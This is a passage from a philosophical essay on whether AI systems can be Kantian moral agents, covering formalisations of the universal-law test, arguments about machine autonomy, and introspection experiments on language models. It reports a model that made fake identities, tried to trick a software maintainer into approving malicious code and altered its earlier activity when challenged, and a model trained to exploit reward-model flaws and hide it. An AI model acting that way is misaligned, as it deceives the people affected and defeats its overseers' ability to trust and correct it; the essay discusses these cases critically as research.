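Singh returned to the formula of universal law and implemented Korsgaard's practical reading of it. She used Isabelle, a program that helps people write proofs and can find some itself. Her maxims follow the standard form of circumstances, act and goal. She calls a maxim effective if the agent achieves the goal by acting on the maxim and would not achieve it otherwise. Her version of Kant's formula prohibits a maxim if it would stop being effective once everyone adopted it. She added this as an axiom to an existing logic of obligation, using about 100 lines of code.

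Writing the formula this precisely revealed a problem that Singh had not found in the philosophical literature. The logic becomes inconsistent if the axiom covers maxims like "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast." Singh therefore limits the axiom to maxims whose circumstances don't already include the act or the goal. She argues that this also makes philosophical sense, since a maxim like the breakfast one can't guide anyone.

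Singh's first application contrasts lies with jokes. In both, someone knowingly says something false, so a program that checked only what people said could not tell them apart. They differ in that a liar's goal requires somebody to believe the falsehood and a joker's does not. Singh adds the assumption that if everyone told a certain falsehood, nobody would believe it. Isabelle can then prove that the lie is prohibited and the joke is permissible.

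Singh's second application is less convincing. In it, a murderer comes to your door looking for his victim, and you say that she isn't at home. Korsgaard argues that this lie would still work if everyone told it, because the murderer conceals his plans and so assumes you don't know he is a murderer. Singh writes Korsgaard's assumptions into the program, and Isabelle proves that the lie is permissible. But according to a comment in the published code, the proof doesn't use those assumptions, because they are too weak to produce a prohibition. The program therefore reaches Korsgaard's conclusion without reproducing her argument.

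Singh also compared her system with the plain logic of obligation and with a 1976 formalisation by Moshe Kroy. She used eight tests, such as whether obligations can contradict each other and whether the system can prohibit violence as well as broken promises. Her system passed all eight, Kroy's passed two and the plain logic passed none. She chose the tests herself and checked her system against them while developing it, so the result mainly confirms that the system works as she intended.

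The most recent attempt is by Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, who presents a logic that includes causes and what agents will. In the main example, Karli promises to repay her friend Jan, knowing that she won't, because she wants money to travel. Olson assumes three facts:

1. Somebody else also wants money to travel.
2. A promise to repay gets someone the money only if the lender believes it.
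3. Lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

Karli wills that everyone who wants money to travel make a false promise. The first fact implies that somebody else then makes one. The third implies that lenders stop believing promises, and the second implies that promises no longer get anyone the money. But Karli also wills her own maxim, which means she takes her promise to be a way of getting the money. She therefore wills both that her promise will work and that it won't, so the logic classifies her maxim as impermissible.

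The third fact is much too strong, however. If lenders stop believing promises as soon as anyone makes a false one, Karli's own lie is enough to destroy their trust. Her maxim then contradicts itself before anyone universalises it, and the proof doesn't need the other people who share her aim. A real lender can go on lending even if one borrower in twenty cheats her. Olson, citing Powers, acknowledges that promising survives occasional failures, and plans to add ways of expressing "few" and "most". The proof would then need many people to lie, which is the situation Kant's test is about.

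Olson's logic can also derive a duty to help others. Karli refuses ever to help anyone because she wants more leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so if her maxim were universal law, nobody would help anybody. But people can't stay alive without some help, and Karli can't will anything unless she is alive. This contradiction doesn't depend on her particular aim, which is how Olson distinguishes wide duties from strict ones. Because the logic attaches a purpose to every duty, Karli's duty is, oddly, to help somebody *in order to have time for leisure*. Her motive resembles that of Kant's prudent merchant, who treats his customers fairly for the sake of his trade.

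### Testing a maxim and having one

Suppose Singh's program is given Tom's maxim and proves that the lie is prohibited, for him and for everyone else. The program has then done part of what Maria does when she judges him. But Maria sometimes needs money too, so by her own verdict she may not tell that lie either. The program never needs money and, like the umpire who could do nothing but umpire, has no aim that the verdict could count against.

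Its user also has to enter Tom's aim. In the flowers example, whether Bob acts wrongly depends on whether the user lists Alice's happiness as one of his goals. Olson likewise says that the logic requires some other process to form the maxim first, and calls this a serious limitation. If someone described Karli's killing of a rival as destroying a collection of cells, the logic might permit it. Singh calls translating real situations into maxims an open problem.

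In *Can artificial intelligence be a Kantian moral agent?*, Chakraborty and Bhuyan (2023) argue against Powers that a Kantian moral agent takes the maxims of *her own* actions, which often come from her inclinations, and asks whether they could be laws. A machine that follows programmed imperatives does not do this. They are right about Kant, but Powers was claiming less than they suggest. By their own account, he asked only for a "simulacrum of ethical deliberation", and that could be useful even if it is not real deliberation.

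A machine could also test its own plans before carrying them out. Suppose a delivery robot calculates that residents open their doors faster if it falsely announces a gas leak. Its plan checker finds that if every courier did this, residents would stop believing the announcements. The checker rejects the plan, so the robot rings the bell and waits. This robot is closer to Maria than a theorem prover is, because the verdict changes what the robot does next.

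The robot still might not be acting on a maxim. The checker reviews the purpose that the planner reports, which may not be what produced the plan. Hooker and Kim would say that the robot then has a cause for its behaviour but no reason. Even if the report is accurate, the checker may only block actions, like the curse that froze the devil's hand. It is a further question whether the robot's goals could be its own.

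### Sanwoolu's proposal

In *Kantian deontology for AI*, Sanwoolu (2025) thinks that AI systems can follow Kantian principles without having maxims of their own. She accepts that they are not Kantian moral agents, because they lack free will and do not give themselves the law. But a child who always tells the truth because her parents forbid lying does what honesty requires, even if she doesn't yet understand why. Sanwoolu wants to treat AI systems similarly, by constraining what they do without holding them accountable for it.

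This part of her argument works, since a machine can act in conformity with duty without acting from duty. An ambulance that never misused its siren would be useful whatever went on inside it. But the comparison with the child also shows that this establishes little about agency, since the child's parents expect her to grow out of simple obedience.

Context is harder to handle. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy objects that Kant's test can judge a maxim only after someone has formed it, and gives no guidance on which facts the maxim should include. In Sanwoolu's example, an agent has promised to give Toby $5,000, and her maxim at first is to keep all promises. She then takes into account that Toby got the promise by threatening her, revises the maxim to allow breaking promises made under duress, and tests the new one. Following recent work on Kant by Vaccarino Bremner and Dunn, Sanwoolu says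 that practical judgement, the ability to connect general rules with particular cases, lets the agent notice the threats and revise her maxim.

Sanwoolu argues that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, have a functional equivalent of this ability. They use self-attention, which weighs how much each word in a text bears on the others. This helps a model treat "lies" differently in "speak no lies" and "he lies down". She thinks that fitting a word to its context resembles bringing a particular case under a general rule, and that a model could therefore do something similar with maxims.

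Working out what a word means is different from judging whether a fact matters morally. A model could interpret the word "threatened" correctly and still treat the threat as irrelevant to the promise. Self-attention determines which parts of a text influence the output, and it can give weight to an irrelevant detail as easily as to a relevant one. Every transformer has it, including those that give terrible moral advice, so the mechanism alone can't show that a model picks out the right facts, and one has to look at the model's behavior.

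Sanwoolu relies on a single conversation with Google's Gemini from 2024. She wrote that Harry had baked bread in an inefficient oven, and asked for his maxim and whether it could be universalised. Gemini's answer suggested that his maxim was to use an inefficient oven even though it wastes energy, and that this fails because universal waste would use up resources. When she asked for other possible maxims, Gemini produced three, with a verdict on each. Using whatever appliances he has would probably fail. Using the oven because he can't afford a better one might pass or fail. Using it just this once while working towards something more sustainable would probably pass.

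Sanwoolu sees sensitivity to context here, particularly in the answer about what Harry can afford, but the evidence is weak. The question contained only one detail that could matter, the inefficient oven, and no irrelevant details for Gemini to ignore. Gemini then gave different verdicts on different maxims without saying which was Harry's, although practical judgement was supposed to include working that out, by choosing among the candidates or asking him. Harry may not have known that the oven was inefficient, in which case waste was no part of his maxim.

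A better test would change one fact at a time. One could tell a model that Toby threatened the agent, or that Toby was wearing a green coat, and see whether only the threat changed its maxim. Even good results would show only that a model picks out relevant facts, not that it does so because of self-attention. Sanwoolu concedes that Gemini at best simulates sensitivity using statistical patterns, and that its reasons were about consequences rather than duty. Her claim that transformers perform the function of practical judgement is therefore a hypothesis that her evidence doesn't yet support.

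She also suggests training a system by inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine observes behaviour and infers the goals behind it. Here the machine would observe people who act on Kant's principles. But a machine that observed only ordinary sales could not tell whether it was learning from Kant's prudent merchant or from an honest one. It would need to see what each does when cheating is safe and profitable. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) make a related point when they distinguish "values" in the sense of what people happen to prefer from "values" in the sense of ethical principles they can reasonably defend. Observing behaviour is a way to learn about preferences, but we learn about ethical principles in a different way.

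The two approaches could perhaps be combined. Singh suggests that machine learning might supply the maxims for a system like hers, so a language model could describe the situation and a theorem prover could test the description. The prover can list every fact it used, which a neural network usually can't do, but this list would not explain why the language model produced that maxim. If the maxim was that Tom borrowed the money to give his friend a chance to be generous, the prover might find nothing wrong with the loan. Maria could be deceived by the same description, but Tom would know that he had wanted the rent money.

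## Whether an artificial agent's aims can be its own

The delivery robot that gives up its false gas alarms goes on trying to deliver parcels quickly, because a courier company built it to do that. Several writers on Kant think that this alone disqualifies it as a moral agent. Their argument has three premises:

1. A moral agent sets its own ends.
2. Designers, training or users fix a machine's ends.
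3. Ends that someone or something else fixes are heteronomous, and so not the machine's own.

If all three are true, no machine is a moral agent. Fedotova, who states the argument most plainly, holds that a machine's "will" is really its developer's, and that any goal it seems to set itself is one a human gave it to satisfy some human want. Even if engineers built a system capable of moral judgement, they would build it for their own purposes, because machines, unlike people, don't want things.

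### Force and influence

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, the second part of his *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant supports the idea that moral agents set their own ends. At 6:381 he defines an end as an object whose idea moves a rational being to act to produce it. Others can force me into actions that serve their ends, he says, but "I cannot be forced to have an end". For example, Tom's landlord can make him scrub the stairs by threatening to evict him. But Tom's end is then to keep his room, and only Tom can make clean stairs his end as well. Kant thinks an end that someone else forced on me would be a contradiction, because setting an end is a free act.

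If nobody else can impose an end on me, I have to constrain myself to adopt the ends that duty requires. In a note, Kant describes a man who won't give up a pleasure, whatever he loses by it, but who drops it at once when he finds it would make him neglect his sick father. Kant says this man proves his freedom in the highest degree because he can't resist the voice of duty. Freedom in this sense doesn't depend on how many options someone has.

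If, as the passage claims, nobody can force an end on anyone, the courier company didn't give the robot an end by building it. Either the robot has somehow made fast delivery its end, or it has no end in Kant's sense and only the company has one. The argument should therefore start from the claim that designers, training or users fix a machine's *goals*, meaning whatever its behaviour is directed at. Its defenders must then show that a goal with this origin can't become the machine's own end.

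Kant's claim is also about force, not influence. Suppose Lena's parents own a pharmacy. They take her to work on Saturdays, praise her when she remembers the names of medicines, and hope that she will take over one day, which she does. Her parents helped cause her to have this end, perhaps deliberately, but they didn't force it on her. If an end were mine only when nothing outside me had caused it, hardly anyone would have ends of their own.

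### Manna and Nath on duty, imperatives and choice

The first of Manna and Nath's three arguments against Kantian machines concerns duty. Powers had suggested that machines might be better than people at doing their duty, because a machine has no weakness of will to stop it from doing what it concludes it ought to do. Manna and Nath reply that such a machine would act merely in conformity with duty, not from duty, because programmers choose its rules to make users happy and it can't do anything but follow them. They compare its actions with those of Kant's prudent merchant and call both amoral.

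This comparison weakens their argument, because the merchant is still a moral agent, so a machine that never acted from duty might be one too. They also say that amoral actions are neither permissible nor impermissible, but charging a child the fair price is permissible.

Second, Manna and Nath argue that AI systems run on if-then rules and that these rules are hypothetical imperatives. They say a programmer who encoded the categorical imperative would turn it into instructions for reaching some goal, so it would no longer be categorical. But the word "if" doesn't make an imperative hypothetical. "If you have borrowed money, repay it" binds every borrower, whatever she wants.

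A better argument appeals to the courier company's motive for installing a rule, but that motive doesn't determine what the rule could be for the robot. The company might install the rule "never deceive residents" only because deceived residents complain, and might delete it if they stopped complaining. This shows that the company's reason for honesty is hypothetical. But a father may teach his son to be honest because liars get caught, and the son may later be honest for a better reason.

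In the last of the three arguments, Manna and Nath say that AI systems lack the freedom Kant requires because they are deterministic and can't go beyond their initial programming. They also object that these systems can't act randomly, as sentient beings can. But if the robot rolled a die to decide whether to knock or ring the bell, its behaviour would be harder to predict but no more its own. Kant believed that human behaviour is deterministic too, as his remarks on automata make clear.

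### Benossi and Bernecker's dilemma

Lisa Benossi and Sven Bernecker, in a chapter of Kim and Schönecker's collection, think that a robot can be responsible even if it could not have done otherwise. They use a kind of example that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made famous. Black wants Jones to kill Smith, and he has a device that will make Jones decide to do it if Jones seems about to decide against it. Jones decides on his own to kill Smith, so Black never uses the device. Jones could not have avoided the killing, but many philosophers hold him responsible for it.

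Benossi and Bernecker assume for the sake of argument that engineers could build a robot with general, humanlike intelligence. If it had a will, that will would be either holy or like ours. A holy will, such as God's, automatically agrees with the moral law. The robot's will wouldn't be holy, because its rules could conflict with what practical reason requires, as when a self-driving car has to protect life but also has a rule to keep its passengers comfortable. Its will would therefore have to resemble a human one, for which the moral law is a command. The robot would then need both autonomy and the moral feelings that Kant ascribes to human beings.

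Benossi and Bernecker draw their account of autonomy from Pauline Kleingeld and Marcus Willaschek (2019). On this reading, people give the moral law its binding force by making it valid for themselves, but they don't invent its content. Benossi and Bernecker think a robot couldn't make a law binding on itself in this way. Its rules would come from an "alien hand", whether someone programmed them or the robot learned them from experience, and it would follow them blindly instead of acting on its own idea of them.

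Benossi and Bernecker's appeal to an alien hand explains where a robot gets the content of its rules. But on the reading they have just adopted, humans don't make up the content of the moral law either, so this can't disqualify the robot. It would be disqualified only if it couldn't make a rule valid for itself, and they say little more than that robots seem unable to do this. That may be true of every robot so far, but they have assumed a robot with humanlike intelligence, and they don't explain why it would still follow its rules blindly.

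A girl who can only recite that seven and five make twelve has to take her teacher's word for it. Once she can count it out, and could catch the teacher in a mistake, she no longer depends on his authority, even though she learned to count from him. Kant thinks the moral law comes from reason, which doesn't belong to any particular person. A being that understood the law would likewise not be subject to whoever taught it.

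Fedotova objects that a human would have to choose any moral principle that went into a machine. But she also relies on the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman, who holds that people can't begin to apply the categorical imperative without some prior moral understanding, which she calls rules of moral salience. People learn these rules in their upbringing and use them to notice when a situation raises a moral question. Maria, for example, has to recognise that her friend is trusting her before she can ask whether she may deceive him. Fedotova concludes that AI lacks this understanding. That may be true, but if human agents have to learn such rules from others, then having to learn them from others can't rule a machine out.

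### Goals that nobody chose

Designers or users don't always decide what a machine aims at. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (Spiegel 2024) starts from the usual technical definition of an agent as something that turns what it senses into actions, with its goals defined by someone outside it. Philosophers accordingly contrast autonomous beings with automata, which only follow a program. Spiegel thinks the boundary is fluid, because systems that learn work fairly independently of their programmers and are more autonomous than a coffee machine. This is true of autonomy in the engineer's sense but not in Kant's, because an agent can be more independent, as a stray dog is than a pet, without being better able to ask what it should live for.

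Training can also produce goals that nobody intended. Suppose the courier company rewards its robot for successful deliveries, and nearly all the successful deliveries during training happen at houses with a lit porch. The robot may learn to head for lit porches. Fedotova says that a machine's unexpected behavior is an error for a human to correct, not a sign of will. It is certainly an error from the company's point of view, just as Lena becoming a drummer would have been an error from her parents' point of view. But we can call a goal an error because it upsets someone's plans without settling whose goal it is.

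Fedotova is still right that departing from a plan doesn't show will. The robot never considered whether lit porches were worth reaching. Its behavior is governed by an accident of its training rather than by the company's intentions, and in Kant's wide sense of heteronomy, such an accident is as much an outside cause as a programmer is.

Other unprogrammed goals are instrumental, meaning that they help a system achieve its programmed goals. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) discusses behaviour that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute reported from cyber-security tests of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. While pursuing its programmed goal, the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to trick one maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its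 earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie treats this as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals.

This sort of inventiveness can be dangerous, but it isn't autonomy. A poisoner can be brilliant at his work without ever asking whether he should poison anyone. Fourie also thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the demanding standard for individual moral agency.

### Original and derived purpose

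*Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) uses the philosopher Charles Taylor's distinction between original and derivative purposes. A computer's purposes are derivative, because it is calculating a payroll only if people use it for that. Taylor says that if someone else ran exactly the same program to calculate pi, the machine would be calculating pi. Humans and animals have original purposes, because things matter to them.

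In Taylor's example, what the payroll computer is doing depends on how people interpret it, and people also designed it for a purpose. Only the second point applies to the delivery robot. If a theatre bought the robot and billed its journeys as a dance, it would still go round a parked van to reach a particular door, and nobody could explain its route without mentioning the door.

Dai applies the distinction to Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model judges answers by a written list of principles. She grants that this might approximate what Taylor calls strong evaluation. Strong evaluators consider what kind of people their actions would make them, as well as what the actions would achieve, so they may refuse to do something cowardly because they want to be brave. But because people wrote the principles, Dai concludes that a model trained on them has only a derived purpose.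 She adds that making a decision doesn't change the model, because producing an answer doesn't alter its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

An artificial agent's aims may be its own even if acting on them doesn't change its weights. A man who can no longer form new memories may refuse to betray a friend, although the refusal won't shape who he is tomorrow. The aims may also be the agent's own even though people wrote its principles. Parents sometimes write rules for their children, who may grow up to care about some of them.

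Original purpose also differs from what Kant requires. Taylor thinks that animals have it, but a dog didn't choose to want food and can't ask whether food is worth pursuing. The dog's purpose is its own in the sense that it doesn't serve anyone else's. Dai therefore needs to show that nothing matters to the model, not just that its principles came from people. She admits that nobody can tell by observation whether a system has an original purpose.

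### Where an aim comes from and whether one can drop it

Philosophers disagree about what makes an aim someone's own. Some look at the aim's history, others at the person's present attitude to it. Four imaginary cases suggest that neither is enough. In one, a hypnotist has told a man to collect spoons, and the man now does so with enthusiasm and invents reasons for it. In another, the courier company builds a second model of its robot, with an extra program that rates the robot's goals and always gives fast delivery the highest rating.

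| | Someone else planned the goal | The agent approves of it | The agent could drop it for a good reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lena, who runs the pharmacy | yes | yes | yes |
| The hypnotised spoon collector | yes | yes | no |
| The first delivery robot | yes | no | no |
| The robot with the rating program | yes | in a way | no |

If an aim that someone else planned could never be one's own, Lena's aim would be no more her own than the spoon collector's is his. If approving of an aim were enough to make it one's own, the spoon collector would own his aim as much as Lena owns hers, and the company could make fast delivery the robot's own aim by adding a few lines of code. Lena differs from the others in the last column. She could close the pharmacy if she found out that it made its money by diluting medicines, whereas the spoon collector carries on even when his family has nothing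 left to eat with.

This fits the first condition of moral agency, but how an agent came to have its aim still matters. The hypnotist used hypnosis because he had no good reason to offer, and his method bypassed the man's ability to consider reasons. Training could do the same to a machine. If the company penalised everything that might lead the robot to abandon a delivery, it would be training the robot not to question its goal.

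Someone could object that a robot able to drop its goal would have to judge the goal by some standard, and that this standard would come from the company too. But Lena also judges the pharmacy by a standard she got from others, the honesty her parents taught her. She can question honesty as well, for instance when a dying customer asks her something he may not want to know. She can't question all her standards at once, because she needs some of them to judge the others. A robot only has to be able to question its standards in the same way.

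In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) is more hopeful about machines than the other writers but considers design a serious obstacle. On this account, a moral agent must have intentional states, such as beliefs and aims, and must be autonomous and able to respond to moral reasons, but it need not be conscious. Gudmunsen argues that artificial moral agents are possible in principle but that none exists yet, because current systems can't be both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons. One example in the thesis is a "moral decision machine", which can respond to moral reasons but defers to others about what is right, so it isn't responsible for what it does.

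This is a good diagnosis, and it matches the difference between the girl who recites a sum and the girl who can count it out. Gudmunsen thinks designed systems are generally not autonomous, though some special kinds of design might produce autonomous ones. The more promising route is to let artificial agents evolve. Humans evolved the ability to respond to moral reasons, and artificial life researchers already build systems that evolve. Even if the resulting agents fell short of moral agency, Gudmunsen expects them to respond to some moral reasons and to offer a non-human point of view on people's own theories.

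Evolution would not make an agent's aims its own just by removing the designer. Natural selection shaped the goals of dogs and spiders from outside, just as an engineer would have. When artificial organisms evolve, someone also has to decide what they need to do to survive. If a researcher keeps only those that share their food, she is designing them as a breeder designs dogs. The real advantage of evolution is that natural selection has no interests, whereas a company has an interest in stopping its robot from questioning its deliveries. But a designer could decide to leave a machine able to question its goals, so this advantage doesn't show that design and autonomy are incompatible.

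### The turnspit and the flute player

Kant considered whether a being with a maker could be free, though he had human beings in mind. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, he attacks the view that an action is free as long as its causes are inside the agent. On that view, a person is free if her own thoughts move her and unfree if someone pushes her. Kant replies that this would be no better than the freedom of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that turns by itself once someone has wound it up (5:97). Her thoughts would still result from earlier events, which are no longer in her power. Kant holds that a being moved by ideas, which Leibniz had called a spiritual automaton, is still an automaton.

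A robot that acts on internal representations is therefore no freer than clockwork, as far as its observable causes go. But Kant believes the same about us. At 5:99 he says that if we knew all of a man's motives and everything that could influence him, we could calculate his future conduct as certainly as an eclipse, and he would still be free. Kant gives the example of children who turn out badly despite an education that did others good. People think they were born villains but still blame them, and the children accept the blame. Kant thinks this makes sense only if their actions express a free choice of character that no earlier event determined.

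Sahu (2021), in *The Kantian Notion of Freedom and Autonomy of Artificial Agency*, connects this position with the third antinomy, a puzzle in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. If every cause needs an earlier one, the series of causes is never complete, so it seems that something must be able to start a series by itself. But such a cause would break the laws that hold our experience together. Kant's solution is that these laws govern things as they appear to us, while freedom may belong to the same things as they are in themselves. Sahu complains that Kant never adequately explains how the two relate, but also suggests that Kant has made half the case for artificial autonomy. His solution helps that case because, if freedom never appears among observable causes, listing the observable causes of a robot's behaviour can't prove that the robot is unfree.

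Critics of artificial agency prefer to quote a passage at 5:101 that mentions Jacques de Vaucanson, a French inventor whose mechanical figures included a flute player. Kant imagines there that human beings exist in time as things in themselves, not only as appearances. God, their creator, would then be the ultimate cause of everything they did, and they would be automata like Vaucanson's. Self-consciousness would make them *thinking* automata, but their sense of acting spontaneously would be a delusion, because the highest cause of their movements would lie "in a foreign hand".

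Fedotova infers that nothing caused by something else can be free or moral, and applies this to AI. But Kant goes on to say at 5:102 that God creates us as things in ourselves, outside time, and so does not cause what we do in time. He concludes that being created makes no difference to our freedom. Having a maker is therefore not enough to make a being unfree.

Unlike God, an engineer works in time, and she arranges parts that later make the robot move, so her role looks much more like the foreign hand that Kant feared. But parents and teachers also act in time, and if this kind of causation destroyed freedom, Lena would have lost hers on those Saturdays in the pharmacy. Kant would answer that there is more to Lena than the causes we can observe. Nobody can observe whether the same is true of a robot, just as nobody can strictly prove that a sapling isn't free. Kant holds that each of us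 is aware of the moral law in our own case, and Lena is far more like us than the robot is. This gives us good reason to doubt that the robot is free, though it doesn't prove that it isn't.

The heteronomy argument thus depends on what it means to "fix" a machine's ends. If it means causing them, the argument applies to humans as well, and Kant can exempt us only by appealing to a freedom that nobody can observe. If it means forcing them on the machine, Kant says that no end can be forced on anyone. The argument excludes machines but not people only if "fixing" an end means leaving the machine unable to question it and act on the answer. That may well be true of the courier company's robot, but it would be a fact about how that robot works, and someone would have to establish it separately for each new kind of machine.

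### Acting under the idea of freedom

In the *Groundwork*, Kant seems to set a weaker condition for freedom. He claims at 4:448 that a being that can't act except under the idea of freedom is, for practical purposes, really free. The laws that go with freedom apply to it just as they would if its freedom had been proved. On the same page, in a sentence Fedotova quotes, he says that reason must regard itself as the author of its principles, independently of foreign influences.

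Maria can't decide whether to lie to her friend by predicting what a person with her upbringing would do, because even if she predicts that she will lie, she still has to decide whether to do it. While she deliberates, she takes the practical standpoint, from which she has to assume that her answer will depend on the reasons she finds.

A chess program somewhat resembles Maria. It examines many moves it will never play, so in a sense it treats them as open, but it doesn't treat winning as open. To act under the idea of freedom, it would have to regard winning as a proposal it could reject, for example because its opponent was a discouraged child. Kant's claim covers every rational being with a will, whatever it is made of, so a machine that could deliberate in this way would not have to prove its freedom first, any more than Maria does.

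But other people can't take Maria's point of view on the machine. They can only look at what it does and how it works, and what it says about its freedom counts for little. Benossi and Bernecker take the passage about Vaucanson's automata to show that being autonomous has priority over being conscious of it, since a thinking automaton would also feel free. A robot's claim that it chose its deliveries freely would be even weaker evidence than such a feeling, because the robot might be repeating a sentence from its training. It would be better evidence if the robot, with no rule about forgeries, took a parcel of forged eviction notices back to the depot instead of delivering it.

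## What experiments show about language models

Researchers have run many experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model learns to continue a text plausibly by training on a vast amount of text, mostly written by people. Unlike a dog, a model can answer questions about its own aim and about others who have the same aim.

An experimenter can check whether a language model reports its own aim accurately and whether it judges others who act for the same aim as it judges itself. On Kant's view, observation can't settle whether the model is free or acts from duty. Unlike a customer of Kant's merchant, though, the experimenter can train the model to pursue a particular aim, so that she knows the right answer before she asks the question. She can also record its internal states, change them, and see whether its answers change too.

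Even an accurate answer may not show self-knowledge. People have what philosophers call privileged access to some of their own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behaviour. It also describes a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly reported its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Song and colleagues found that the model had relied on features of the sentence that any reader could use. Similarly, a man may work out that he is nervous by seeing his hands shake, which other people can see too.

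### Reporting what training put there

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained finished models further on a narrower task) to make risky choices. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that these models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked how they would choose between two lotteries.

Many people are risk-seeking too, so a model might call itself risk-seeking for other reasons. Plunkett and colleagues made guessing much harder by fine-tuning two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to weigh the features of their options by randomly generated numbers. For instance, a model choosing between flats might have to count a quiet street three times as heavily as a short commute. Lindsey reports that the models could state these numbers accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

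No book or website could have told them the numbers. But the models may have stored them as facts about themselves, the way a man knows his blood group, without observing anything about how they decide. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, note that Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. (This is a different Singh from the one who programmed Korsgaard's test.)

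*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another control, used by Binder and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and it did better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Song and colleagues object that models are good at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself, so the first model could have done better without any special access to its own states. Similarly, a woman may predict her identical twin's lunch order better than a waiter who has served the twin for years, even though she can't read her twin's thoughts.

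Models answer more general questions about themselves less well. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, giving each a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or always choosing the cheapest home. They then asked the copies questions such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. In the Qwen3 family of models, fewer than 10% of the answers described the habit, and larger models did no better than small ones. This is consistent with the result about risk, because Betley and colleagues asked directly about the kind of choice they had trained the model to make, while a model asked a general question has to find the right topic first.

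Shenoy and colleagues then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its habit. They trained it on copies whose habits they knew, then attached it to copies it had not been trained on. With the adapter, the smallest Qwen3 model described its habit in 37.7% of answers and the largest in 77.3%. These models therefore contain information about their habits that they hardly use when they answer questions about themselves without the adapter. They also act on their habits without it. A model that keeps mentioning tidal pools and can't say that it does doesn't seem to be guided by an idea of its aim, as the merchant is when he calls back a short-changed child.

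Another test by Shenoy and colleagues bears more directly on the first condition, knowing one's own aim. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit the flaws of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. If the reward model favoured long recipes, for example, the trained model would write long recipes. It had 52 such behaviours, all serving the aim of getting a high score. When Shenoy and colleagues asked it 100 general questions, it admitted to two of the behaviours without the adapter and to 16 with it. It never said that it was trying to get a high score.

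Of the parts of a maxim, the adapter revealed some of the model's circumstances and actions but not its end. Maria would be in a similar position if she could report that she borrows from friends towards the end of each month but didn't know that she does it to pay the rent. The comparison may be unfair to the model, because Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter to describe one behaviour at a time. An adapter trained to describe purposes might do better.

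### Planting a thought

Lindsey's own experiments, announced in Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (October 2025), test whether a model can notice something happening inside it. While a model processes a text, each of its layers, or stages of computation, produces numbers called activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activations and subtracted the average pattern for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, which is a little like planting a thought. Lindsey calls this method concept injection.

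Lindsey told each of nine Claude models from Anthropic that researchers might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, a model had to say yes and name the right concept, and it had to report the injection before it mentioned the concept. Otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded about 20% of the time when the injected pattern had the right strength and went into the right layer. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the nine models claimed to detect one.

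In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection had clearly affected the answer, but the model didn't report it.

Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no, and it still answered no. This suggests that the injections don't just make the model more likely to say yes. They might instead make it more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming to detect a thought might only be a way to bring the concept up. To test this, Lindsey invited the model to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

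In a second experiment, about intentions, Lindsey gives the model a sentence unrelated to bread and asks which word comes to mind. Lindsey then writes the answer "bread" for the model and asks whether it meant to say that. The model normally replies that it was an accident. If Lindsey injects the pattern for "bread" into the activations from *before* the answer, the model more often claims that it meant to say "bread", and it makes up an explanation of why the word came to mind. Injecting the pattern for another word, or injecting "bread" only after the answer, doesn't have this effect.

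So the model apparently decides whether it meant the word by checking what it was about to say, as well as reading the conversation. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that a model knows its own intentions. The made-up explanation doesn't count against this very much, because people also invent reasons. The hypnotised spoon collector does, and he still knows that he is collecting spoons. But meaning to say "bread" is a very small intention, with no further purpose that the model could get right or wrong.

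### Noticing that something is odd

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on large models that anyone can download. These models could also detect that something had happened, but they often couldn't identify what. Their guesses tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple.

Singh and colleagues suspected that the models notice only that their state is unusual. In Lindsey's design, a model's state is unusual exactly when someone has tampered with it, so the results can't show which of the two the model detects. They therefore added trials in which the prompt pushed the model strongly towards a concept but nobody changed its activations. Four downloadable models often reported an injection in these trials too, even though they had been instructed to distinguish the two cases. They may have mistaken an unusual state for tampering.

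This weakens the conclusion that detecting an injection takes anything like self-observation. It doesn't refute Lindsey's results, because researchers outside Anthropic can't access the internals of the Claude models, so Singh and colleagues had to test others. They point out that a program could follow a simple rule and print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations got too large. It would be right most of the time without understanding itself.

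*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) takes the opposite view. It uses tests designed to separate self-knowledge from inferences that an outsider could make, and concludes that leading models have privileged access to their own policies (their dispositions to respond in certain ways). It also finds that doing well on one task doesn't simply carry over to others. The two sides disagree partly about what introspection is. Singh and colleagues would say that privileged access isn't enough for introspection, since everything a model does depends on its internal states. For example, a model deciding whether a film review is favourable uses internal states that no reader of the review can see, but nobody would call that introspection.

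### Whether models only repeat what people say

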